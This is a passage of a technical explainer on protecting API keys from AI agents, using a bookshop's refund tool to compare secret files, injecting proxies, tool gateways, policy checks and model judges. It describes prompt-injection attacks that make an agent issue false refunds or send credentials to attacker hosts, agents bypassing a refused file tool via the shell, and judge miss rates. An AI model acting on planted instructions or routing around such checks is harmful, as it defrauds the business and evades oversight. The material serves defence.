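The distinction is sound, but the file doesn't enforce it very well. When a program first tries to read the file, the user gets a request for approval. According to 1Password's 2025 documentation, once the user approves, every process can read the file until 1Password locks. In instructions from July 2026, 1Password has users test the file with `cat .env`, a shell command that prints its contents. Codex can also run shell commands, so if the user has approved the bookshop's access, it seems that Codex could run the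 same command without a further request. The Stripe key would then enter the context as a tool result.

The user may also approve the wrong reader. In eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a user of Anthropic's coding agent plans to refuse access when the agent is only looking through a folder and grant it when an application starts. He worries that he could confuse the two when the agent itself launches the application, but considers this the best balance he has found between security and convenience.

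By the four questions, 1Password keeps the secret out of the model's context in normal use, but code the agent launches can read it. The secret also works from anywhere for as long as Stripe accepts it. A press release on Business Wire claims that secrets never leave 1Password, but the same passage describes injecting them into an authorised process. The integration still improves on a plain `.env` file, because nothing stays on the disk and the user has to approve the first access. 1Password also sensibly tells users to replace any key they previously kept in plain text, because moving it doesn't undo earlier exposure.

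### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. NVIDIA's promotional pages give conflicting accounts of how it handles keys. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) says the agent receives credentials as environment variables, yet the agent's code never handles the real keys. *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) says the keys are not in environment variables that the agent can read directly.

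According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the environment variables contain placeholders, and a proxy outside the agent's process replaces them with the real credentials in outgoing requests. An agent that prints all its environment variables therefore doesn't reveal the real credentials. This is much stronger protection than 1Password's file, because the program that makes the request doesn't need the real credentials either.

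But how well the placeholder protects a credential depends on the rules for replacing it. NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, documentation from May 2026, lists restricting credentials by destination and program as future work. At that point, the service addresses in a credential's profile did not limit which outgoing requests could receive the credential. A separate network policy limited which addresses the agent could reach. If that policy allowed both GitHub and a site where an attacker could read incoming requests, a tricked agent might send the GitHub placeholder to that site. The proxy could then fill in the real token, exposing it to the attacker even though the agent had never read it.

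### Browser sessions and signed links

Some credentials are created while the agent is working. When someone logs in to a website, the site sends the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser returns with each later request in place of the password. A copy of the cookie often works in another browser until the session ends, which makes it a bearer token.

Suppose the shop's agent uses a browser to check parcels on a courier's website. Even if a program fills in the password, the browser stores a login cookie afterward. If the browser runs on the agent's machine, code the agent launches may be able to read that cookie. Using a placeholder for the password doesn't prevent this. OpenShell's proxy, as NVIDIA describes it, leaves cookies and responses unchanged, so a cookie from a site would reach an agent in the sandbox intact. The shop could instead run the browser on a separate machine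 and let the agent only send clicks and keystrokes and receive screenshots. The agent could then use the courier account without access to the cookie file.

A signed link is a web address that includes a cryptographic signature and usually an expiry time. Storage services use these links to share private files, and anyone with the link can open the file without logging in. If `get_order` returned a signed link to a customer's invoice, the model would read it in the tool result and could pass it to any code or include it in a reply. The link would work from any computer until it expired. It would open only one file, but by the four questions the agent would still hold a credential.

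A mediating layer can pass the agent a link that works as a credential even if it never reveals its own keys. Sweeney's draft bans the stored credential from every response to the agent, but an invoice link is a new credential, created by the service. So is a password-reset link in an email, which may give control of a whole account rather than access to one invoice. To keep the agent free of credentials in the strict sense, the layer has to recognise these links in the results and replace them, or fetch the file and pass on only its contents.

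## How a credential is attached outside the agent

In credential injection, a mediating layer adds the real credential to a request after the request leaves the agent. The layer can be a network proxy, which alters web requests created by the agent's own code, or a tool gateway, which takes a tool call and creates the web request itself. Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes both and places them outside the environment where the agent runs.

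### The refund through a network proxy

A network proxy receives web requests from other programs and forwards them. The shop's refund code uses HTTPS, which encrypts a request so that only the payments service can read it. A proxy can't add a key to an encrypted request, so an injecting proxy has to decrypt it first.

To do that, the proxy needs a certificate that the agent's programs accept. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a hostname, and programs accept it if the signature comes from a certificate authority they trust. The shop therefore adds the proxy's certificate authority to the trusted list on the agent's machine. The proxy can then produce an acceptable certificate for `payments.example` or any other host.

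The $60 refund on order 4417 now takes these steps:

1. The model produces the same tool call as before, and the program runs the code for `refund`.
2. The code reads the payments key from an environment variable, which now contains only a placeholder. It writes a request with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header.
3. A setting called `HTTPS_PROXY` directs the request to the proxy. The proxy presents its certificate for `payments.example`, the code accepts it, and the proxy decrypts the request.
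4. The proxy looks up the hostname in its rules and finds that requests to `payments.example` get the shop's payments key.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, opens its own encrypted connection to the payments service, checks that service's certificate and sends the request.
6. The payments service makes the refund. Its answer travels back through the proxy to the code, and the program adds it to the context.

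ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a guide to building agents, includes a small demonstration in which an agent's container requests a page from a private wiki. The container's log shows that it sent no token, the proxy's log shows that it added an `Authorization` header, and the wiki's log shows that the request arrived with a valid token. The wiki token doesn't appear in the container's environment variables. The wiki uses unencrypted HTTP, so the proxy doesn't have to decrypt anything.

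Often the agent doesn't need a placeholder, because the proxy can add the header that carries the credential. According to Infisical, a company that sells software for storing secrets, placeholders are useful when a service requires the credential somewhere other than a header, as Telegram does in the web address. Infisical says they also help with some programs, and often agents, that won't attempt a request until they have something that looks like a key.

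### The refund through a tool gateway

With a tool gateway, the code for `refund` runs on the gateway. The agent's program sends the gateway the model's tool call, which contains the order number and amount, along with a token that identifies the agent. The gateway fetches the payments key, writes the web request and sends it over an ordinary HTTPS connection. It then returns the outcome as a tool result. Since the gateway makes the connection itself, it doesn't need to decrypt anyone else's traffic.

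The table lists what each party can read in the two versions.

| Party | Network proxy | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Order number, amount, result | Order number, amount, result |
| Agent's program and the code it launches | The web request with a placeholder, and the response | The tool call and the result |
| Mediating layer | The decrypted request, the key, the response | The tool call, the key, the request it writes, the response |
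| Payments service | A normal refund request with the real key | A normal refund request with the real key |

The shop has one payments key, but services such as GitHub issue a separate token for each user. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* explains how the commercial edition of agentgateway obtains these tokens. Suppose an employee's agent calls a GitHub tool for the first time. The gateway finds no GitHub token under her identity, so it returns an error with a web address. She opens the address in her browser and gives GitHub consent, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens. When the agent repeats the call, the gateway adds her token and passes the request to an MCP server, which calls GitHub.

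Posta writes that the MCP server receives a request with a valid token in the header, though he also writes that the server never sees the credential. A server that receives the token can read it and write it to a log, as many of the MCP servers that Yan and colleagues examined do with secrets. This design keeps the token away from the agent, but the company still has to trust whoever wrote the MCP server.

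A network proxy is easier to add to an existing agent, because it works with most programs that send web requests and needs no new tools. However, it restricts the agent's code less. ZenML points out that its proxy adds the header to any call to an allowed host, whatever the path or method. If the shop's key can also change the bank account that receives the shop's money, a tricked agent with a shell tool could write that request, and the proxy would add the key. The agent couldn't make that request through a gateway whose only payment tool is `refund`. For the shop's three fixed tools, a gateway is the better choice. A proxy better suits a coding agent that runs `git`, package installers and its own scripts, because a gateway would need many tools to cover them.

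A proxy can only add keys to traffic that reaches it. Most common command-line tools follow the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting, but Anthropic warns that some programs connect directly, including the standard `fetch` function in Node.js unless the developer changes a setting. The service rejects these direct requests because they carry no key or an invalid one, so the task fails but the credential isn't exposed. Developers can redirect all traffic to the proxy at the network level, though the agent's programs must still trust the proxy's certificates.

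### Docker and Infisical

Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in isolated environments, with an injecting proxy outside the sandbox on the developer's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the real keys normally stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. The key for each built-in service can go only to a fixed list of domains. An OpenAI key can go to four domains, and a Mistral key to one. Add-on packages from other sources need the user's approval for each credential and for the domains that may receive it.

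The proxy adds keys only to HTTPS requests and forwards plain HTTP requests without them. Some options weaken the protection. An add-on can use a setting that passes a real OAuth token into the sandbox, and on Linux machines without a keychain the keys sit in an ordinary file. Docker can also fetch a key by running a command on the developer's computer. Docker tells users to keep that command's files out of any folder the sandbox can write to, because otherwise the agent could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox with access to keys.

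Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* describes a proxy that runs on a separate machine and can serve many agents. Each agent has its own identity and sends a short-lived token with every request. The proxy checks with Infisical which services that identity may use, then fetches the keys under its own separate identity. The agent's identity can't read the keys. By default, the start-up program refuses to launch an agent whose identity has that access, because the agent could bypass the proxy.

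The proxy rechecks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds, so an agent can keep using a key for up to a minute after someone withdraws its access. Infisical also limits what the proxy holds by keeping the main signing key for certificates on its own servers. The proxy gets a seven-day certificate, which it uses to sign 24-hour certificates for individual hosts.

Infisical's *Agent Proxy* gives an example close to the shop's refund, a rule that adds the company's Stripe key to requests to `api.stripe.com`. Infisical has since deprecated this product in favour of Agent Vault, which uses the same method. According to Infisical, a company can also use Agent Vault to restrict a service to certain HTTP methods and to addresses that begin with a certain path. The shop could use this to allow requests to `/refunds` and refuse those that change its bank details.

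### Anthropic's own systems

Anthropic uses injection in Claude Code on the web, where each session runs in a cloud sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), `git` in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing code only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

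Anthropic describes another system in which it wanted to stop attackers from taking tokens out of the sandbox and using them to start new, unrestricted sessions. It considered narrower tokens, but their safety depends on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic therefore stores OAuth tokens for MCP tools in a vault, and the agent calls the tools through a proxy that accepts a token tied to the session.

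For `git`, the same system uses the repository's token during set-up to copy the code into the sandbox, then connects the token to the local copy. Anthropic writes that the agent never handles the token. But if `git` stores it in the usual way, as part of the repository's address, code in the sandbox could read it from a configuration file. Claude Code on the web avoids this risk because the GitHub token never enters the sandbox.

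In another account of its defences, Anthropic argues that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model. But the proxy can still send a credential to the wrong place.

### Binding a credential to a destination

An injecting proxy needs a rule for which requests get the key. If it replaced the shop's placeholder in every request, a tricked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would fill in the payments key. NVIDIA's OpenShell had this gap in May 2026.

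To prevent this, the rule for each credential names the hosts that may receive it. Exact hostnames are safest. Infisical and Docker also allow patterns such as `*.github.com`, which covers any single name in front of `github.com`. Such a pattern allows every matching server to receive the credential, including a forgotten test machine.

The proxy must also check that it has reached the named host. An attacker who can tamper with hostname lookups might direct `payments.example` to his own server. Checking the server's certificate before sending the key protects the key, because the attacker can't normally get a valid certificate for that name. *Credential proxy*, part of the documentation for the command-line secrets tool fnox, describes this check. fnox also refuses to connect to private network addresses by default, and connects only to addresses it has checked. Infisical's older proxy checks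 certificates for HTTPS but also adds credentials to plain HTTP requests, which have no certificate to check. Infisical therefore advises keeping services that use plain HTTP inside the same trusted network.

A key sent to the right host can still leak if the proxy puts it in the wrong part of the request. Suppose the payments service lets the shop attach a note to each refund, and the proxy replaces placeholders anywhere in a request. A tricked agent could put the placeholder in the note. The payments service would then store the real key as text, and anyone who could read the refund could copy it. Infisical has the administrator choose where placeholders are replaced (the path, query, headers or body) and describes this choice as the security boundary. Docker replaces them only in selected headers, which prevents this attack but doesn't work for services that need the key in the address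 or body.

### Where injection gets difficult

A service can answer with a redirect, which sends the program to another address. If the agent's code follows the redirect, the new request goes through the proxy, which looks up the new hostname and adds a key only if a rule covers that hostname. If the proxy or gateway follows redirects itself and copies the headers, it may send the real key to an address that nobody approved. An attacker can exploit this if any page on the trusted host redirects visitors to whatever address is given in the link.

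Private registries, which store software images, sometimes tell a program to log in at a different host. Docker's proxy sends the stored credential to that host only if the relationship between the registry and the host is built in or the user has approved the exact host and path. The proxy refuses if the path has even an extra slash at the end.

Some programs accept only a certificate or key that their developer specified in advance, which is called certificate pinning. They reject the proxy's certificate even if the machine trusts it, so a proxy can't inject anything into their traffic unless someone changes the program. A gateway can avoid this problem by replacing the program with its own tool. Programs that keep a separate list of trusted authorities pose a milder version of the problem. Infisical sets six environment variables to point programs to its certificate authority, and a program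 that reads none of them will report a certificate error.

Signed requests are a problem for placeholders. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires the client to compute a signature from the request and a secret key, and the key is never sent. If the agent's code signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. The proxy has to compute a new signature, so it needs to know the service's exact signing method. A gateway avoids the problem because it writes and signs the whole request.

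Docker lets code in the sandbox request signatures for SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote machines. SSH can use an "SSH agent", a small program that holds private keys and signs on request. Docker forwards these requests from the sandbox to the developer's computer, so code in the sandbox can use a private key but can't copy it. Malicious code in the sandbox could presumably request signatures too, for as long as it has access.

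A web proxy can't handle SSH. Infisical advises using HTTPS with a token instead, which works for `git` but not for every remote machine. Databases also have their own protocols, and Infisical offers a separate gateway for them. The agent connects to a port on its own machine without a password, and the gateway adds the database credential at the other end of the connection. Because each protocol needs its own software, a company that adds a web proxy may still have database passwords on the agent's machine.

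Finally, a service may return the key to the agent. "Echo" services, which developers use to test requests, send back whatever they receive, and ordinary services sometimes repeat a request's headers in an error message. In a demonstration in Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works*, Claude Code sends a placeholder to Postman Echo, an echo service, and the reply contains the real credential that replaced it. Unless something filtered the reply, Claude then received the real credential, though Infisical writes that only the placeholder was ever in Claude and presents the demonstration as proof that the replacement works.

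A company can avoid this by not binding keys to hosts that repeat them, but it may not know which hosts do. fnox replaces a repeated secret with the placeholder. Docker masks repeated secrets in several common encodings, but only custom secrets that users define. It warns that a service could return a secret in a form the proxy doesn't recognise.

### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues tested injection in Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. The vault combines features of a proxy and a gateway. The agent's code chooses from a list of connectors, each of which stands for an outside service, but it writes its own web requests. The vault then adds the credential to requests for the connector's declared host. Kenney and colleagues list four properties that such a system should have:

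- **P1, non-observability.** The code can't read the credential in its environment variables, its own requests or the usual credential files.
- **P2, origin binding.** The vault attaches the credential only to requests for the connector's configured host.
- **P3, no ambient identity.** The sandbox has no cloud account of its own that could stand in for the vault.
- **P4, centralised lifecycle.** The vault manages each connector's state, type and scope centrally, and shows the code these details without the secret.

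The researchers ran two experiments in Corvic's own sandbox, each with one connector. In one, they used FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and looked mainly for exposed credentials. In the other, they used GitHub and also tested whether an authenticated request would work. They wrote down the expected outcome of each probe beforehand.

As a positive control, a request to the connector's own service had to succeed with authentication. As negative controls, echo services had to report no `Authorization` header, and an unrelated service that requires a key had to report that none was present. Both kinds of control are necessary because a sandbox with no network access or a vault that never attached a credential would also leak nothing.

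All 16 probes had the expected outcome. The GitHub request succeeded although the code had supplied no credential. The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained no recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. A request the code prepared for GitHub had no `Authorization` header, so the vault must have added one later. Three echo services received no credential. OpenAI's service replied that authentication was missing, which suggests that the vault had not sent it the GitHub token. The researchers also tried the internal addresses where Google's and Amazon's clouds give credentials to programs on their machines, and both attempts timed out after six seconds.

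The FRED connector, however, failed because the vault was configured to put the key in the `Authorization` header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. No credential leaked, and Kenney and colleagues report the failure as evidence that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure they are configured correctly. They scored it separately from the security probes, so the total of 16 out of 16 counts the working GitHub connector as a pass but leaves out the FRED failure.

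The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a test of P2. Without a successful call, nothing shows that the vault attached the FRED key to any request, so the key's absence from the echo services proves little. The GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated service, is better evidence for P2. However, its echo services were hosts that should never get the key, and the experiments didn't test what happens when the connector's own service repeats the key.

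Corvic's researchers tested their company's product using their own account and probes they chose. They acknowledge that the study is small and not a certification. They did not repeat any trials, and they did not test redirects, interference with hostname lookups, OAuth token renewal, browser tools or a declared service under an attacker's control. They searched for secrets using known formats, so they could have missed a key in an unusual format. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents, separates customers or logs access. The paper reports no probe result for P4.

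Kenney and colleagues then rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
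| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgements. The experiments offer some support for the low scores on credentials sent to the wrong host or found in the environment, but none for the fall in the prompt injection score from 25 to 12, because no probe involved a planted instruction. The small improvement for connectors with too many permissions is more convincing, since a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a vault attaches the token. Kenney and colleagues say that the scores for this threat and prompt injection change least, but in their own figures the connector score changes least, by 3 points, while the prompt injection score falls by 13. They propose running an established prompt-injection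 benchmark against the vault, which would replace the rating of 12 with a measurement.

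## Checking a request before it reaches the tool

A layer that adds the payments key to every request for the right host will also add it to requests for false refunds. The layer therefore also has to validate each tool call before letting it through. This check has to happen outside the model, because a planted instruction that makes the model request a refund can also make it approve the refund.

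### The reference monitor

The idea comes from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried that someone with a legitimate account would write a program to read other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

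- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why existing systems failed. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but stopped enforcing this limit whenever the operating system acted for the program. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because nobody could verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

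The second requirement is now called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as checking authority on every access to every object.

An agent with a shell tool resembles the Air Force's malicious user because it has legitimate access and can run any program it writes. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied Anderson's requirements to coding agents and concluded that rules in the prompt meet none of them. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they also found that access checks applied only to individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell.

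*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy gateway between an agent and its MCP server and claims that it meets all three requirements: every call passes through the proxy, the agent can't change the rules because the proxy runs as a separate process, and people can test each layer of rules on its own. The first claim holds only if the agent has no other path to the tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about mediation in general.

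Keeping credentials away from the agent helps close the other paths. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) makes its broker unavoidable by having the target systems reject every credential except the broker's. The shop gets the same protection if its mediating layer has the only copy of the payments key. Withholding credentials doesn't prevent actions that need none, such as deleting local files, so those require a sandbox.

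The size requirement is the hardest one for gateways to meet. A person can check a ten-line policy by reading it, but the program that enforces it may also decrypt traffic, interpret several data formats and store keys. *Tether* (2026) and *Agenra* (2026) each present a policy engine written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Such proofs exposed two bugs in the gate that *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes, but the gate's guarantees still depend on every action passing through it.

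### Kinds of check

Checks on a tool call differ in what the layer has to know. The table gives examples for a refund.

| Kind of check | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Is there one order number and one positive amount? | The tool's schema |
| Destination and method | Is this a `POST` request to `/refunds` at the payments service? | The layer's configuration |
| Values | Is the amount within the limits? | The policy and the order record |
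| Entitlement | Does the order belong to the customer who wrote the ticket? | The ticket and order records |
| Rate and volume | How much has the agent refunded today? | The layer's own counters |

A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends checking the form of each call twice. A setting on the model can restrict its output to calls that fit the schema, and code in front of the tool then checks types, ranges and lengths again. AWS puts business rules, such as a maximum payment, in the gateway so that a company can change them without changing its tools.

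Form checks catch the model's slips but do little against prompt injection, because a fraudulent refund request can be well formed. To detect one, the layer usually needs facts about the order and the customer, and it has to get them from a source the attacker can't influence. If the `refund` tool took the customer's number as an argument, a tricked model could supply the number of whoever owns the order.

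To enforce limits on volume, the layer has to keep track of earlier calls. *Agenra* does this with counters. It allows a call only if enough of the limit remains, and deducts the call from the counter before the tool runs so that the agent can't use the same allowance twice.

### A refund policy

The shop's policy for refunds can be short:

```
For refund(order_id, amount), called while handling ticket T:

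  1. The order belongs to the customer who wrote T.
  2. The amount is no more than the order's total.
  3. The amount is no more than $100.

Allow the call if all three rules hold. Otherwise deny it.
```

The last line follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything that hasn't been explicitly permitted. The shop's own software assigned the open ticket to the session, so the layer can identify it. The layer then looks up the customer and the order's total in the shop's database.

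Suppose the ticket about order 4417 contains a planted instruction to refund $900 on order 9020, which belongs to someone else. The model produces both calls.

| Rule | $60 on order 4417 | $900 on order 9020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same customer | Passes | Fails |
| 2. Within the order's total | Passes, since the total is $60 | Passes if the order cost at least $900 |
| 3. No more than $100 | Passes | Fails |
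| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The layer adds the payments key to the $60 request and never sends the other request. It doesn't need to recognise the planted instruction, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

If the model requests the $60 refund three times, each call still satisfies all three rules, and the shop may pay out $180 on a $60 order. Rule 2 should compare the order's total with the sum of this refund and all earlier ones. Even then, a harmful call can satisfy every rule, as when a customer gets $60 by lying about a missing parcel.

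The $100 limit also blocks genuine refunds on larger orders. *Agenra* has a third outcome, "pause", for calls that match a permission but don't yet meet all its requirements. The shop could use this to hold a $150 refund until a supervisor approves it. In *Agenra*, an explicit prohibition takes priority over a pause, so a forbidden call stays blocked even if someone approves it.

When the layer refuses a request, it has to tell the agent without revealing too much. AWS recommends error messages that give the category of failure but no internal details. For example, if the layer named the owner of order 9020, a tricked agent could pass the name on to the attacker.

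### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a general system for such policies. A small client sits between the agent's program and its tools. Before each tool call, the client sends the details to a central server and waits for its decision. According to Luo and colleagues, adding the client to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, and adapters exist for several common frameworks.

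The server can check a call against fixed rules or have a language model or a person review it. A policy can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and earlier calls in the session. The shop could use the session history to stop an agent from emailing an outside address after reading customer records, even if the agent is allowed to do either one alone.

The paper does not measure how many attacks AgentGuard stops, how many legitimate calls it blocks, or how much delay it adds. The paper compares AgentGuard with ten other systems only on features.

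The design also has a weakness by Anderson's standard. The client enforces the server's decisions from inside the agent's program. If the payments key is on the same machine, code that the agent launches can bypass the client and call the payments service directly. AgentGuard would be much harder to bypass if the layer that holds the key also enforced the server's decisions.

### A second model as judge

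Fixed rules work well for the shop because `refund` has two arguments with clear meanings. But a shell command can do almost anything, and its text may not show which files it will change. *Tether* points out that earlier reference monitors for agents assume structured calls with known effects. Many coding agents therefore use a second language model to review risky actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge. Fixed rules let through safe actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic tuned this step to block too much rather than too little. If the answer is to block, the model reasons at length and decides again. Anthropic tested the judge on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial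 attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

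People may catch fewer dangerous commands than an automated check does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request in which the researchers had substituted a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they see, which suggests that people who have to approve every call soon stop reading the requests.

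For the shop's refunds, the fixed rules are better than a judge. Rule 1 stops every refund on another customer's order as long as the shop's records are correct, whereas a judge would probably miss some. The rules also always give the same answer to the same request.

Judges also have trouble checking argument values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that they tended to accept a value that appeared in their input and reject a correct value whose source they couldn't see. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, didn't solve this. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, no judge did better than chance. The shop's judge might likewise accept order 9020 and $900 if it read a ticket that mentioned them.

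*ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a particular tool or the model. Its judge compares the call with the user's authenticated request and denies the call when uncertain. Other systems, such as CaMeL, use fixed rules to track where values come from and where they may go. *ToolFence* suits a personal assistant better than the shop, where the employee's only request is to deal with the open ticket. That request contains no order number or amount, so the judge has little to compare the refund with.

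A judge is more useful for things that rules can't describe, such as whether a reply to a customer reveals another customer's information. It can also review calls that have already passed the rules. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this order at the software company Gusto, where a proxy restricts agents' permissions before auto mode judges their actions. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends investigating when a judge disagrees with a fixed rule's rejection, and never letting the judge override the rejection automatically.

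### The agent's stated reasons

An agent can attach a reason to a call, for example that a supervisor has approved a $900 refund. The layer should ignore the reason when deciding whether to allow the call, because the reason may come from text an attacker wrote. A ticket could falsely claim that a supervisor approved the refund, and the agent could repeat the claim. If a call requires approval, the layer should look up the approval in the system where supervisors record it.

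Anthropic removes Claude's own messages and all tool results before its judge sees an action, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. This prevents Claude from persuading the judge to make a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in tool results away from the judge. When Anthropic left this text in, the judge did worse on overeager actions. But without it, the judge can't tell whether an identifier came from a real lookup or Claude made it up. The shop's policy avoids this problem because the layer looks up the order itself.

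*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents exceed their permissions, applies a similar rule when reviewing what an agent has done. Its judge must give saved files and server logs priority over the agent's own account of its actions. The shop can still log the agent's stated reasons, since they may help staff work out how an attack succeeded.

### Removing unnecessary data from a call

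A legitimate call can still contain information the tool doesn't need. For example, if the payments service accepts a note with each refund, the agent might write that the customer was in hospital when the parcel should have arrived. Refusing the whole refund because of the note would be excessive, so the layer could remove the note and let the refund go ahead.

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested how often agents share unnecessary private data by giving 20 everyday tasks to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained such data. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this to between 36% and 76%. The tasks all involved personal information, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower.

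ToolMinimize intercepts each call and looks for private data. It then uses the tool's schema and some rules for common tools to decide what the tool needs, and it deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens the rest. To measure the effect, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost, which adds up the following product for every private item:

```
sensitivity (1 to 4) × exposure (0.2 to 1) × necessity (0 or 1)
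```

Exposure depends on how much the user can trust the service, and necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field and 1 if it doesn't. In Li and Xu's example, an agent checks the weather near a cancer hospital and sends an outside service the hospital's name, street address and postcode. These fields have sensitivities of 4, 3 and 3, so the call's score is 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which reduces the score to 0.

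On 307 calls from the three models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds, although the slowest 1% of calls took over ten seconds until Li and Xu added a time limit. These reductions cover only the private data that ToolMinimize detected. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, and an optional language-processing component raised this to 73.9%.

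Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call remained valid, but only in the sense that it fitted the schema and kept the fields marked as necessary. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches in which ToolMinimize had removed the address. In a separate test on 20 harmless inputs, it rewrote two unnecessarily.

ToolMinimize isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so the shop would still need its refund policy. The layer should apply that policy to the rewritten call, because that is the call that reaches the tool. Some arguments shouldn't be rewritten at all. If the layer reduced a $900 refund to $100 to satisfy rule 3, it would issue a refund that nobody had requested.

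### When the checker and the tool read a call differently

A check is worthless if the tool understands the call differently from the checker. Suppose the agent's code sends this request body:

```
{"order": "4417", "amount": 60, "amount": 900}
```

When a request contains two fields with the same name, some programs keep the first and others keep the last. If a refund request includes the amount field twice, the layer might check a refund of $60 while the payments service reads $900.

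Researchers in language-theoretic security study such mismatches. They generally advise defining exactly which inputs are valid, rejecting everything else, and interpreting the whole input before acting on any of it. The mediating layer should therefore reject the duplicate field and write a new request from the values it has checked, instead of forwarding the agent's original text. A tool gateway already writes its own requests, but a network proxy that only replaces a header forwards the original body. If a company wants a proxy to enforce a refund limit, the proxy should rebuild the body as well.

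A similar failure occurs when a product runs something other than what a person approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action even though nothing had changed between the two. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command but ran it with hidden arguments. Santos-Grueiro excluded errors in parsing commands, so the 12 cases don't show how common those errors are, but his remedy also helps with them. An approval must name the exact operation, target and contents, and the service compares these with what it is about to do.

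### When conditions change after the check

In Santos-Grueiro's other five cases, an approval was correct when given but no longer matched the facts when the agent acted. In one, OpenClaw had approval to run a script, but the script's contents changed before it ran. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

If the shop's layer receives two requests to refund $60 on order 4417 at almost the same moment, it looks up earlier refunds for each request, finds none, and sends both.

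Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. The service also requires one complete justification, not a combination of parts from several. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on an order, and the order then changes because half of it has arrived. She approves a refund on the changed order but later withdraws this approval. Only the original approval is still active, and it refers to the old order. If the service checked separately whether some approval was active and whether some approval matched the current order, the refund would pass the first check because of the original approval and the second because of the withdrawn one, although no valid approval covers it.

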